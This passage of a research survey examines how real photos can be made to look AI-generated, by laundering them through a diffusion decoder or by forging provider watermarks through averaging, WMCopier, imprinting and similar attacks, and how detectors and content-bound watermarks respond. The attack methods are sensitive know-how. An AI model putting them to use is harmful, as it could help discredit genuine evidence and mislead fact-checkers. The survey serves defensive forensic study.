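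The decoder doubles the grid three times, from 64 to 128, 256 and 512 points across. It computes every pixel of the new frame, including those in areas that seem untouched, and replaces the finest detail with its own. Its upsampling adds the regular peaks that classifiers detect. Stable Diffusion uses the same decoder as the last stage of creating a picture from a text prompt, so a laundered photo and a generated one share that stage.

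The classifier that Mandelli and colleagues fooled with laundered faces had not been trained on any. They then added photos laundered with four versions of Stable Diffusion to its training data, labeled as synthetic. After this training, the classifier flagged every laundered photo in the test as synthetic, along with 5.74% of the untouched real faces.

Laundering also damages evidence of where a photo came from. The researchers used a tool that identifies the camera model from traces in the picture, and its accuracy fell from 96.15% to between 39% and 57%. The traces were weaker but had not disappeared, because random guessing, to which the researchers compare the lower figures, would pick the right one of the 28 camera models less than 4% of the time. This result does not settle whether the noise fingerprint of an individual sensor survives.

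### Detectors that flag laundered photos by design

Some developers now train detectors to label altered copies of real pictures as fake, which is the result someone disguising a real picture as AI-generated would want. A common problem in training is that if the real and fake examples differ in size or subject, a classifier may learn those differences and fail on new pictures. To address this, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, passed every real picture through the generator's autoencoder, without any denoising, and labelled the copy fake. The two versions are almost identical, so the classifier has to learn the decoder's artefacts.

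Mandelli and colleagues call this same operation laundering. Such a detector treats a laundered photo of a real event as a typical fake. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) describes the same approach on a larger scale, with a million pieces of original pictures and a million rebuilt pieces. Two of the four detectors that Mavali and colleagues attacked were also trained on rebuilt real photos, although those photos had gone through the whole diffusion process.

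This training makes sense for catching ordinary fakes, but it leads developers to count flagging a rebuilt real photo as a success in their tests. A detector can therefore score better on these tests while becoming more useful to someone trying to discredit a real photo.

Other detectors use the autoencoder directly, without training a classifier. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes one that passes the disputed picture through an autoencoder and measures how much it changes:

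reconstruction error = d(x, D(E(x)))

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and d measures how different two pictures look. A picture that came from that model's decoder should change little when it passes through again, so a low error counts as evidence of AI generation. A laundered photo has already been through the decoder, so we can infer from the principle of the method that it should also give a low error.

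In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found that calculated changes of three or four steps in 255 were generally enough to make three such detectors no better than guessing. They altered only generated pictures, raising the reconstruction error so that the pictures would pass as real. Discrediting a real photo requires lowering its error, which they did not test, though laundering should have that effect.

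Some real photos may get a low error without any attack. Smooth areas such as a plain background are easy to rebuild, and the two newer detectors in the study include corrections for this. Demchenko and colleagues also note that newer autoencoders generally rebuild pictures more accurately than older ones. These detectors can try several autoencoders and keep the lowest error, so adding a very accurate one may lower the error for real photos too.

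### Planting a fingerprint without a generator

If a generator's fingerprint is a regular pattern, someone might add it to a photo without using the generator. The experiments closest to testing this so far have had other aims.

Wesselkamp and colleagues estimated a GAN's fingerprint as the difference between the average spectrum of its pictures and that of real ones. They then removed the fingerprint from generated pictures in several ways, including by subtracting this difference. They did not try the reverse, adding it to real photos, and their results suggest that this would not fool every detector. Subtracting it misled one detector in 73.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the GAN and the type of picture. The success rate against two others never exceeded 10.4%, because each detector relied on different parts of the fingerprint. Failing to fool some detectors would matter less to someone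 discrediting a real photo, who may need only one detector to flag it.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Untraceable DeepFakes via Traceable Fingerprint Elimination*, imitated generator traces in real photos by shrinking and enlarging them and applying ordinary edits such as blurring, added noise and compression. They then trained a network to restore the originals and used it to clean generated pictures. Although trained without any generated pictures, the network prevented six tools from identifying the correct generator in 97.08% of cases on average.

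This could mean that ordinary resizing leaves traces like those of a generator, which would be a problem for real photos that have passed through several apps. The study supports this idea only weakly, because the success rate was still 95.32% when the researchers left out the resizing step, and they never checked whether detectors mistook the altered real photos for AI images.

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 methods for identifying which of 12 generators made a picture. They tried both to remove a generator's fingerprint from a picture and to forge one, so that the picture seemed to come from a different generator. Forgery was harder than removal, and its success varied widely with the generator being imitated. No method was both accurate and robust against every kind of attack.

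The forgeries started from generated pictures, so the results do not measure how easily a real photo could acquire a generator's fingerprint. But the tools tested choose only among the 12 generators and have no category for real photos, so they would attribute any real photo to a generator, even without forgery. Their output is informative only if other evidence has already established that the picture is synthetic.

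A secret key can make this kind of forgery much harder. *SPRINT* (2025) describes a method that uses a key to hide from attackers what the checker will test. The method identified the right generator among 12 with 99.17% accuracy, and attackers who knew how it worked succeeded in at most 1% of attempts to remove or forge a fingerprint. A key may help less against laundering, because the decoder's traces are genuine and the attacker doesn't need to know what the checker looks for.

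### When compression leaves the traces

A real photo can also pass through a neural decoder without anyone intending to disguise it. Ordinary JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail by a fixed formula. JPEG AI, a newer standard, uses a neural encoder to reduce the picture to a compact set of numbers and a neural decoder to rebuild it when someone opens the file. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder works in much the same way, although its purpose is to let the image generator work with a smaller representation of the picture.

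A classifier that has learned to detect decoder artefacts may flag a photo that a phone or website has only compressed. The risk should depend on how closely the compression decoder resembles the decoders that produced the classifier's training images. It should also rise with stronger compression, because the encoder keeps fewer numbers and the decoder has to supply more of the detail.

Photos that a phone stores only in a neural format would be harder to defend as real than laundered ones. The bystander can answer a laundered copy by producing the original, which has no decoder traces, but here the earliest file already contains them. Developers could train classifiers to treat such photos as real, but the classifiers would then have to ignore traces similar to the ones they use to catch fakes. An AI image saved in the same format might then escape detection.

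### A third answer: real but AI-processed

One remedy for laundering is to give the detector a third category besides "real" and "AI-made". The detector by Mandelli and colleagues does this in two stages. The first separates untouched photos from images output by a generative model. The second sorts the flagged images into laundered photos and fully synthetic pictures.

Laundered photos are recognisable because they skip the step in which the model removes noise to build a scene. The researchers filtered out most of the pictures' visible content and compared the average spectra of what remained. Real photos had most of their energy at low frequencies and no peaks. Fully synthetic pictures from three of the four models had energy spread more widely. Laundered photos had spectra much like those of real photos, but with peaks from the decoder.

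On unaltered files, the second stage had an AUROC of 0.994. The table shows how it performed at its standard threshold after common edits.

| Edit before the test | Laundered photos correctly recognised | Fully synthetic pictures mistaken for laundered photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.9% |
| JPEG compression (the stronger of two levels) | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Shrinking to half size | 62.2% | 1.7% |
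| Enlarging to double size | 98.8% | 14.0% |
| Shrinking, then enlarging, by a factor of four | 95.4% | 14.5% |

The first column of figures shows the errors that harm the bystander, in which the detector fails to recognise a laundered photo and classifies a record of a real event as fully synthetic. This happened to about 5% of the unaltered files but to 38% of those shrunk to half size, as websites commonly do with pictures. A different threshold would have avoided much of the increase, but an examiner may not know that a picture has been resized and so may not know to change the threshold.

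The tests also favoured the classifier in some respects. The pictures were all faces, and the laundered ones came from the same four versions of Stable Diffusion used in training. The researchers also excluded untouched photos from the second-stage test, so it is unclear how the second stage would label the 5.74% of real photos that the first stage wrongly flags. A label of "fully synthetic" would be much worse for the person relying on the photo than a label of "laundered".

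In newer work, Yao and Juarez made a classifier with several possible answers give the one they chose, though only for some pictures. An attacker could similarly launder a photo and then add a small calculated change to move the result from "laundered" to "fully synthetic". Mandelli and colleagues tested ordinary edits, but not an attacker who knew about the second stage.

A more principled test would look separately for signs of the two parts of the generating process, noise removal and the decoder. A laundered photo should show signs of the decoder only. One of the detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked scores each part separately, so it is a natural starting point. On unaltered pictures from the image generator Midjourney, however, the noise-removal score was close to chance. The researchers had calculated it with a version of Stable Diffusion, which could easily handle both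 the real photos and the Midjourney pictures. The test may work better with the generator that made the picture, but examiners often do not know which one that was, and companies keep many generators private.

The boundaries of the third category are also unclear. Mavali and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI-generated image when AI has edited only part of it. Image-to-image tools can add a little noise to a photo before rebuilding it, or so much that hardly any of the photo remains. Mandelli and colleagues studied only the case with no added noise, in which the content stays the same. As the noise increases, the tool starts to change faces and objects. A single "AI-processed" label, like a watermark message for pictures made from uploads, would leave readers unsure whether the content had changed.

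The label would also need a clear definition, or people might assume that AI had done everything, as they apparently did with Altay and Gilardi's undefined headline labels.

If AI had changed only part of a picture, a map of the altered areas would be more informative than a single label. *AEROBLADE* reports that its method can find areas a model has filled in within a real photo, so a map might show whether the envelope is one of them. A map would not help with a laundered copy, because the decoder has rebuilt the whole frame.

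## Laboratory tests on copying AI watermarks onto real pictures

Making a real photo test positive for a watermark requires copying a particular company's signal closely enough to pass that company's test. Researchers have done this with many watermarks from academic papers and with one that Amazon was using at the time.

An attack can discredit a genuine recording only if it works on an existing photograph. Some studies instead put a stolen watermark on a newly generated picture. This could help someone blame a provider or one of its users for an offensive image, but it could not discredit a bystander's video.

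### What counts as a match

Many watermarks carry a short message in bits (ones and zeros) that identifies the provider or its model. Stable Signature, a watermark developed at Meta for pictures from Stable Diffusion, carries 48 bits. To check a picture, the detector extracts 48 bits from it and counts how many match the provider's message. Compression and resizing corrupt some bits, so the provider doesn't require all 48 to match. It might accept 41 or more, for example.

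The detector extracts 48 bits from any picture, marked or not. If there is no mark, each bit should agree with the message about half the time, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 41 matches is then:

P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003

Here C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 48 bits agree. About 88 million of the 281 trillion possible strings would pass, so the detector would flag about 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures.

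The provider needs a stricter threshold if it also wants to identify which customer made a picture. If each of 100,000 customers has a different message and the detector tries them all, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least one message rises to about 3%.

Both figures apply only when nobody is trying to forge the watermark. A forger copies a message that the provider has already embedded, so the bits no longer match just by chance. If a forged copy gets each bit right 95% of the time, it will almost always reach 41 matches. Raising the threshold to 44 would cut accidental matches to fewer than one in a billion, but about nine in ten of these forgeries would still pass.

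### Averaging many marked pictures

To copy a watermark, a forger estimates the hidden signal from pictures that carry it, then adds the estimate to a picture that doesn't. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) showed how simple this estimation can be.

Researchers averaged a collection of watermarked pictures, pixel by pixel. The scenes blur together because they differ from picture to picture, but a watermark signal that is the same in every picture remains. Subtracting the average of many unwatermarked pictures, which can be unrelated ones from the internet, removes most of what is left of the scenes.

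Averaging more pictures gives a cleaner copy of the watermark. Suppose a pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 255, typically varies by 60 levels from one picture to another. An average of 100 pictures varies by about 6 levels, and an average of 5,000 varies by less than 1. Any remaining traces of the scenes appear as smudges when the forger adds the estimate to a photo.

Averaging works best on marks that are nearly the same in every picture. Yang and colleagues mainly tested whether they could remove twelve watermarks, ten for pictures and two for sound. They also tested forgery on Tree-Ring, the semantic watermark that resisted purification in Saberi and colleagues' experiments. Tree-Ring's pattern leaks from the starting noise into the finished pictures as a faint ripple. The detector accepted all of the forgeries, even when the researchers estimated the pattern from only five marked pictures.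 However, the pictures that received the mark came from an image generator, not a camera.

In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on 100 real photographs. After they averaged 5,000 marked pictures, the Tree-Ring detector accepted 90% to 100% of the photos as watermarked, depending on which image generator had produced the marked pictures.

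The damage to the photos varied a lot. Researchers often measure it by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two pictures pixel by pixel and is higher when they are more alike. At 30 decibels (dB), pixel values typically differ by about 8 levels out of 255, and at 20 dB by about 25. Photos with the averaged marks added had PSNRs from 17 to 29 dB. The distortion was visible when Müller and colleagues averaged only ten pictures.

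The averaging attack failed completely against Gaussian Shading, another semantic watermark, which uses a different pattern for each picture. Yang and colleagues had reported removing this mark by averaging. Müller and colleagues attributed the disagreement to a mistake in the earlier test, which had reused the same secret key and random number for every picture. If they are right, averaging works against providers that reuse the same mark, and a provider can defeat it by varying the mark.

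In tests reported in *Beyond Detection* (2026), a forger with five marked pictures copied 80% of one watermark's bits correctly. That share rose to about 92% with 100 pictures and then levelled off. Against a second watermark, it stayed near 51%, about what guessing gives.

### WMCopier and Amazon's watermark

Copying a watermark that adapts to each picture requires a better estimate of the mark than an average. *WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to make that estimate. If every picture in the model's training set carries the same watermark, the model learns the mark without being given a description of it.

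The researchers trained a model on 5,000 watermarked pictures. They then added some noise to an unmarked photo and had the model remove it. Each removal step moved the photo slightly towards the kind of picture the model had trained on, so the restored photo carried the watermark. Turning a photo completely into noise before restoring it badly damaged what it showed. A final adjustment brought the pixels closer to the original while keeping the watermark.

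The forger in this study never uses the detector and doesn't know how the watermark works. An earlier method, Watermark Faker, needed pairs of pictures with and without the mark, which providers rarely release because they add the mark during generation.

Dong and colleagues tested four published watermarks on three sets of real photographs and one set of AI pictures. On the real photos, the forged Stable Signature marks matched 96% to 98% of the 48 bits, or 46 to 47 bits on average, well above a threshold of 41. The researchers counted a forgery as successful at a much looser threshold, which would also accept 5% of unmarked pictures. At least 99.9% of the real photos with forged Stable Signature marks passed it. Across all four watermarks, 89% to 100% of the forged real photos passed, with PSNRs of about 31 to 35 dB. Averaging, which the researchers tried for comparison, got only 11% of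 pictures past the same detectors.

They also attacked a commercial system, Amazon's Titan image generator, which watermarks its pictures. Amazon offers a tool that checks for the mark. The researchers generated 5,000 Titan pictures from ten prompts, trained their model on them, and forged the mark onto 400 other pictures. Amazon's tool found the watermark in 399 of them, nearly always with its highest confidence rating. Three hundred of the 400 were real photographs, and the tool attributed 299 of those to Titan. The researchers then forged the mark onto further photographs from private collections and the web, and the tool attributed all of them to Titan.

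These forgeries had PSNRs of about 32 to 33 dB, and Dong and colleagues regard anything above 30 dB as generally indistinguishable from the original by eye. The researchers estimate that collecting 20,000 marked pictures may cost about $800, so 5,000 would cost about $200.

The researchers reported the problem to Amazon, which updated its system on 28 March 2025. Amazon said in its statement that the update improves "watermark detection robustness" without reducing accuracy, but did not explain how it works or how many forgeries now get through. The attack therefore shows that a major company's public detector could be fooled into attributing real photos to its model, but it does not show that Amazon's current detector can be.

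The researchers could not test the attack on SynthID because Google had not opened its detector at the time. The section on tools in public use discusses a disputed claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID.

Forged marks are more fragile than genuine ones. The forged Stable Signature photos kept about 42 or 43 of their 48 bits on average after JPEG compression, but only 31 to 33 after a slight blur. A provider that required at least 41 bits would usually reject the blurred copies. This does little to help the bystander, though, if the official's allies publish a detection result from before the copy went online.

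An examiner also cannot identify forgeries by checking whether the mark is fragile. Dong and colleagues found that genuine marks already exposed to mild noise broke as easily as forged ones. However, the attack failed against Tree-Ring, whose detector accepted 3% to 6% of the forgeries at a threshold that accepts 5% of unmarked pictures.

### Copying a mark from one picture

A forger may not be able to collect thousands of pictures with the same watermark message, especially if the provider changes the message for each customer or date. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) needed only one marked picture to forge a watermark.

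The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, added artificial waves, lines and noise to copies of ordinary photos, and trained a model to score the clean version of each pair higher. The training used no real watermarks. They then altered a watermarked picture little by little to raise its score. The model gives higher scores to pictures without faint artificial patterns, so these changes tended to remove the watermark. The researchers used what they had removed as an estimate of the watermark and added it to other photos.

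They tested this by copying marks from 100 photographs onto 100 others. They measured the share of the hidden message that the detector recovered, where guessing would give 50%:

| Watermark | One marked picture, preference model | 100 marked pictures, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 59% |

The preference model, which copies the watermark from a single picture, also damaged the images less than averaging did, with an average PSNR of 31.3 dB against 26.2 dB. It can still blur natural fine texture, such as the surface of water.

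These figures are the share of message bits that matched, not the share of photos a detector would flag. Their significance depends on the length of the message. MBRS carries 256 bits, so 83% is about 212 matches, while an unmarked picture would match about 128. Chance would practically never produce 212 matches, so a detector that only rules out chance matches would accept the copied watermark.

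TrustMark and Video Seal both adapt their marks to the picture, so averaging does poorly against them. But Video Seal's detector largely ignores what the picture shows, so it will accept a mark taken from a different scene. TrustMark's detector does take the picture into account, and its mark was the hardest to forge. Three of the paper's authors had helped develop Video Seal. The paper recommends training detectors to reject marks that come from another picture, and the next section covers watermarks built to do this.

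### Marks in the starting noise

Semantic watermarks resist most of these methods because the mark is in the grid of random numbers the model starts from, rather than in a pattern on top of the picture. Many starting grids can lead to a good picture of a cat, so the provider can choose one with a hidden pattern. The choice affects things like the arrangement and details of objects.

The provider checks for the mark by running the process backwards. An encoder turns the picture back into a grid, and the model reverses the steps that would have produced it, adding noise until it reaches an estimate of the starting grid. This works approximately even without the original text prompt. The detector then looks for the pattern in the estimate.

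Tree-Ring's pattern is a set of circles in the frequency spectrum of the starting noise. The detector calculates the probability that an unmarked picture would match the circles this closely by chance, and reports a mark if that probability is low enough.

Gaussian Shading hides a message in the signs of the numbers. In one common setting, the grid has 16,384 numbers and the message has 256 bits, so the provider repeats each bit 64 times. It then encrypts the repeated bits, and each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number. Encryption makes the signs look random, so averaging the pictures would reveal no common pattern. To read the message, the detector decrypts the recovered signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

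The vote makes the mark very tolerant of errors. If someone recovers the right sign for only 60% of the numbers, with the errors scattered at random, the vote would still recover about 95% of the message. The detector doesn't require a perfect message either: with 256 bits, a threshold of 153 matches (about 60%) keeps accidental matches to about one in a thousand.

Encryption doesn't stop a forger from copying the watermark either. The forger can reproduce the signal that carries the message without reading the message, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they don't understand.

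### Imprinting a mark on a real photo

Providers that use semantic watermarks assume that forgers can't run their model backwards because the model is secret. Müller and colleagues, whose study Ruhr University Bochum publicised, found that a different model often works well enough. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which anyone can download, to attack watermarks in pictures from four other generators. One was a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained further on anime, and two, PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, had a different design and were trained separately.

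In the attack the researchers call imprinting, they run one watermarked picture backwards through Stable Diffusion to estimate its starting noise. They then encode a real photo and adjust the encoded version until running it backwards gives nearly the same noise. The decoded photo shows the original scene but seems to have started from the marked noise, so the provider's detector finds the watermark when it runs the photo backwards through the provider's own model.

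Müller and colleagues copied watermarks onto 100 real photographs. With the largest changes they allowed, the Gaussian Shading detector identified 95% to 100% of the photos as watermarked, at a threshold set to accept one unmarked picture in a million. It also attributed them to the user whose watermark the researchers had copied, so a provider investigating such a photo would trace it to an innocent customer rather than the forger. In Saberi and colleagues' method, the forger had to request the marked picture, so an identifying mark would lead back to the forger.

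Tree-Ring was harder to forge when the target generator differed more from the researchers' own model. Its detector flagged all of the photos with marks copied from the anime generator, 99% with SDXL (a larger Stable Diffusion model), 84% with PixArt-Σ and 23% with FLUX.1. The researchers say that FLUX.1 is the least similar to their model and that Tree-Ring's signal is weaker than Gaussian Shading's. Still, a forger can try several marked pictures and publish the one that works.

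Imprinting damages the picture more than attacks on pixel watermarks do. The PSNR was about 20 dB, though Müller and colleagues think this overstates how bad the photos look, because the attack shifts edges slightly and so changes many pixel values. Outlines of large objects survived well, but small faces and text changed noticeably. To avoid this, the researchers left chosen areas out of the adjustment and pasted the original pixels back over them at the end. A forger could do this with the official's face, so that the most closely examined part of the picture would look exactly as the bystander filmed it.

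Stricter thresholds didn't solve the problem, because many forgeries matched the mark as well as genuine marked pictures did after compression or added noise.

Imprinting ends with the decoder of a public image generator, so it also launders the photo. An AI-image classifier might then flag the copy too, as one did with the faces that Mandelli and colleagues laundered. Nobody seems to have tested this on imprinted photos. If classifiers do flag them, a fact-checker could get positive results from both a watermark detector and a classifier and wrongly treat them as independent evidence.

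Müller and colleagues' second attack, reprompting, uses the same noise estimate with a new text prompt to generate a picture that carries somebody else's watermark. In the basic version, the detectors accepted 66% to 99.5% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries and 13% to 97% of the Tree-Ring ones. But reprompting cannot start from the bystander's photo, so it doesn't help the official.

Other researchers now use these attacks to test new watermarks. *SemBind* (2026) describes imprinting and reprompting as much more powerful than averaging. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) adds a harder test in which the forger has the provider's diffusion model. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports a watermark whose detector accepted imprinted pictures no more often than clean ones.

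### Redrawing a photo from marked noise

Imprinting is slow because the forger has to recalculate the whole backward process for every small adjustment. On the hardware used in *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), imprinting took about 20 minutes per picture, while the paper's own attack, Plug-and-Plant, took 4 to 29 seconds.

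The method starts like imprinting, by estimating the starting noise of one marked picture. The second step relies on a type of diffusion model already used to sharpen or repair photographs. These models normally start from random noise and redraw a photo, using the original as a guide. Zhu and colleagues replaced the random noise with the noise estimated from the marked picture, and the redrawn photo carried the mark.

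The tests used real photographs of scenes and faces, six of these models, and marks from four image generators. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of forgeries that the detector accepted across all the models and photo sets.

| Generator that made the marked picture | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 99–100% | 65–100% |
| Animagine XL | 100% | 30–89% |
| PixArt-Σ | 61–100% | 20–72% |
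| FLUX.1 | 69–100% | 2–13% |

The Gaussian Shading figures use a looser threshold than Müller and colleagues used, accepting one in a thousand unmarked pictures as watermarked instead of one in a million. For Tree-Ring, both studies accept 1% of unmarked pictures, and the FLUX.1 result is poor in both.

Zhu and colleagues argue that their forgeries look better than imprinted ones, and most of them score higher on automatic measures of how sharp and natural a picture looks. But for the photographs of scenes, the forgeries generally differed more from the originals than the imprinted pictures did, as measured by PSNR. The model that left the strongest marks also produced some of the poorest-looking pictures.

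The test photos suited the method because they were small and low-quality, so a repair model could improve them. In a sharp photo, the model may replace real detail with invented detail. An examiner with the original could then expose the forgery by comparing a number plate or a face in the two versions. Without the original, the copy might look like a better-quality version of the same picture.

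### The cost of using the wrong model

These results suggest that forgers do better when their model resembles the provider's. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, tried to explain why with rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of how accurately a compressed file can represent the original.

They treat the forger as someone who has to rebuild the marked starting noise from a lossy copy, namely the finished picture. The *rate* is how much information about the noise the forger gets. The *distortion* is the average squared difference between the forger's estimate and the true noise. Their result sets a minimum for the distortion:

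D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))

R is the rate and σ² is the variance of the noise, a measure of how widely its values spread. D_irr measures how differently the two models would reconstruct the noise from the same picture. I_pen is the information the forger loses because of that difference. As the forger gets more information, the second term shrinks towards zero, but D_irr remains. More computing power can't remove D_irr, although a more similar model can reduce it. The proof assumes the noise follows a bell curve, and the researchers present it as an abstraction rather than an exact description of how diffusion models work.

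The minimum limits how accurately a forger can copy the noise, but a detector can still accept an inaccurate copy. Lee and colleagues tested Gaussian Shading with a forger using Stable Diffusion 2.1, and measured an error of 0.53 when the provider used the same model and 1.55 when the provider used FLUX.1. Two unrelated grids of noise would differ by about 2 on this scale, so the FLUX.1 estimate was closer to a random guess than to the truth. Yet when the researchers imprinted marks onto 100 real photographs, the FLUX.1 detector accepted 88% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries. A majority vote over hundreds of copies of each bit can recover a message even when the estimate is only slightly better than chance.

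Tree-Ring and three similar watermarks, which hide their patterns in the frequency spectrum, have less of this protection against errors and so were harder to forge. With FLUX.1 as the provider's model, forgeries succeeded 14% of the time for Tree-Ring and at most 1% for the other three. When the provider used Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same model as the forger, every forgery passed for all six watermarks tested. Providers whose models are public are therefore the least protected against forgery. A watermark based on the pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn resisted forgery much better, but it could also fail if the provider and forger used the same model.

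The leftover error can help expose a forgery. The provider can compare the noise it recovers from a disputed picture with the noise it originally used. The two should point in nearly the same direction in a genuine marked picture, but their directions differ more in a forgery. For the imprinted photographs, this test separated forgeries from genuine marked pictures with an AUROC between 0.968 and 1.000, and did worst when the forger had the provider's model. The researchers acknowledge that a heavily damaged genuine picture can look like a forgery. The test also needs the original noise, so the bystander would have to rely on the provider to run it.

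### The attacks compared

The table gives results for the pictures that each attack altered or created. PSNR compares a forged photo with its original, and a higher figure means less damage.

| Attack and study | What the forger needs | Picture that received the mark | Success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, Yang and colleagues | 5 or more marked pictures and some unmarked ones | Newly generated | Tree-Ring: 100% | Not compared |
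| Averaging, Müller and colleagues | 5,000 marked pictures | Real photo | Tree-Ring: 90–100%; Gaussian Shading: 0% | 17–29 dB |
| WMCopier, Dong and colleagues | 5,000 marked pictures | Real photo | Four published watermarks: 89–100%; Amazon before its update: 99–100% | 31–35 dB |
| Preference model, Souček and colleagues | One marked picture | Real photo | 61–100% of the message bits | 31 dB |
| Imprinting, Müller and colleagues | One marked picture and a public model | Real photo | Gaussian Shading: 95–100%; Tree-Ring: 23–100% | About 20 dB |
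| Reprompting, Müller and colleagues | One marked picture and a public model | Newly generated | Gaussian Shading: 66–99.5%; Tree-Ring: 13–97% | No original to compare |
| Plug-and-Plant, Zhu and colleagues | One marked picture, a public model and a photo-repair model | Real photo | Gaussian Shading: 61–100%; Tree-Ring: 2–100% | 18–28 dB |
| Imprinting, Lee and colleagues | One marked picture and a public model | Real photo | Gaussian Shading: 88–100%; Tree-Ring: 14–100% | Not compared |

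The success rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different photos and thresholds. Lee and colleagues' threshold for Tree-Ring forgeries was ten times stricter than Müller and colleagues'. WMCopier's figures for the published watermarks use the loosest threshold, though its forged messages were often accurate enough to pass a much stricter one.

WMCopier is the most worrying result for someone defending a real photo, because it copied a watermark that a company was using and did little damage to the picture. Semantic watermarks can be copied from a single picture, but Dong and colleagues noted in 2025 that no provider had yet deployed one. Souček and colleagues' method also needs only one picture and works on the more common type of watermark, but they didn't test it on a commercial detector.

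These tests also used small still pictures. Most were between 128 and 512 pixels across, while a phone photo has dozens of times as many pixels. Souček and colleagues handle larger photos by estimating the mark on a small copy and then enlarging the mark. For the other attacks, a forger could shrink the photo first, which few people would notice on a phone screen. Yang and colleagues applied averaging to two audio watermarks, but only to remove them, so none of these experiments tested whether someone could copy a mark onto a genuine voice recording.

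## Watermarks tied to the content they mark

Most of the laboratory forgeries worked because the watermark did not depend on the picture carrying it. A *content-dependent watermark* carries a message derived from the picture, like the signed embedding that Fairoze and colleagues proposed. The detector reads the message and checks it against the picture, so a mark copied from an AI-generated picture onto a real photo should fail.

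### One scheme, step by step

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, describe a scheme that works on both photographs and AI pictures:

1. Captioning software writes a short description of the picture.
2. The provider signs the description with its private key, which gives a 512-bit digital signature.
3. The description and the signature go into a QR code.
4. A neural network hides the QR code in the picture.
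5. To check a picture, the same network runs backwards and recovers the QR code. The checker tests the signature with the provider's public key, then captions the picture again and compares the two descriptions.

A forger can't create a signed message but can copy a whole QR code. Only comparing the descriptions would expose the copy, but Zhou and colleagues call that comparison supplementary and measure accuracy only by whether the signature is valid.

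They rely instead on the difficulty of hiding a copied code in another picture. They tried blending a copied code faintly into a similar picture, and training a substitute network to embed it. The code was unreadable in the examples they show of both methods, but they give no success rates. They also assume that the forger lacks the provider's network. If the provider released the network so that journalists could check pictures themselves, a forger could run it forwards to write a copied code into any photo.

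The mark is fragile in ordinary use. It remained readable after JPEG compression only at quality settings above 84 out of 100, and much JPEG software defaults to 75. It survived heavy darkening but failed when images were brightened by much more than 10%.

### Tying the starting noise to a caption

A provider using a semantic watermark has to choose the starting noise before there is a picture to describe. *SEAL* (Arabi, Witter and colleagues, 2025) works around this by first generating a trial picture from the same prompt. Software captions the trial picture and turns the caption into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. Captions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

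The noise for the final picture has 1,024 patches. For each patch, the caption's direction determines seven bits, and these bits and a secret key determine the patch's random numbers. To check a picture, the detector captions it and rebuilds the noise that this caption would have produced. It then counts how many patches match the noise it recovers by running the model backwards. If that recovery were perfect, a picture made from the marked noise would on average have this many matches:

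matches = 1,024 × (1 − θ/180°)⁷

Here θ is the angle between the original caption and the new one. The detector required only 12 matches. Captions 45° apart give about 137, while a forgery that reuses the noise for an unrelated scene, with a caption at 90°, still gets about 8 by chance.

Because the margin is so small, the result depends heavily on how many matches the detector requires. Two papers that share several authors tested SEAL against reprompting, in which the forger reuses a marked picture's noise to generate a different scene. *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) required 12 matches, and the detector accepted 7% of the forgeries. *IRIS* (Feng, Gao et al., 2026) accepted any picture with more than one match, and 70% of the forgeries passed. The lower threshold probably explains most of the difference.

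Gao and colleagues also made forgeries that kept the original picture's main subject and changed smaller details. SEAL accepted 81% of these, with an average of about 135 matches. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so many different pictures can have the same caption.

### Deriving the mark from the finished picture

Feng and colleagues' scheme, IRIS, does not use the trial picture. The provider generates a picture normally and computes a 24-bit code from what it shows. The code and a secret key determine a ring-shaped pattern. The provider then reruns the last 10 of the 50 generation steps with this pattern faintly mixed in.

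The detector recomputes the code from the picture it is checking. A single wrong bit would produce an unrelated pattern, so the detector also tries about 2,400 nearby codes out of 16.8 million possible ones.

At a threshold that accepts 1% of unmarked pictures, IRIS accepted 1% of reprompted forgeries and 1% of real photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to carry a stolen mark. Gaussian Shading accepted every forgery of both kinds.

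The test on real photographs is the most relevant to the bystander, but the attack it used may have been weak. That attack succeeded against Tree-Ring only 10% of the time, whereas the imprinting attack of Müller and colleagues succeeded on nearly every photo when the forger's model resembled the provider's. Feng and colleagues do not report testing imprinting.

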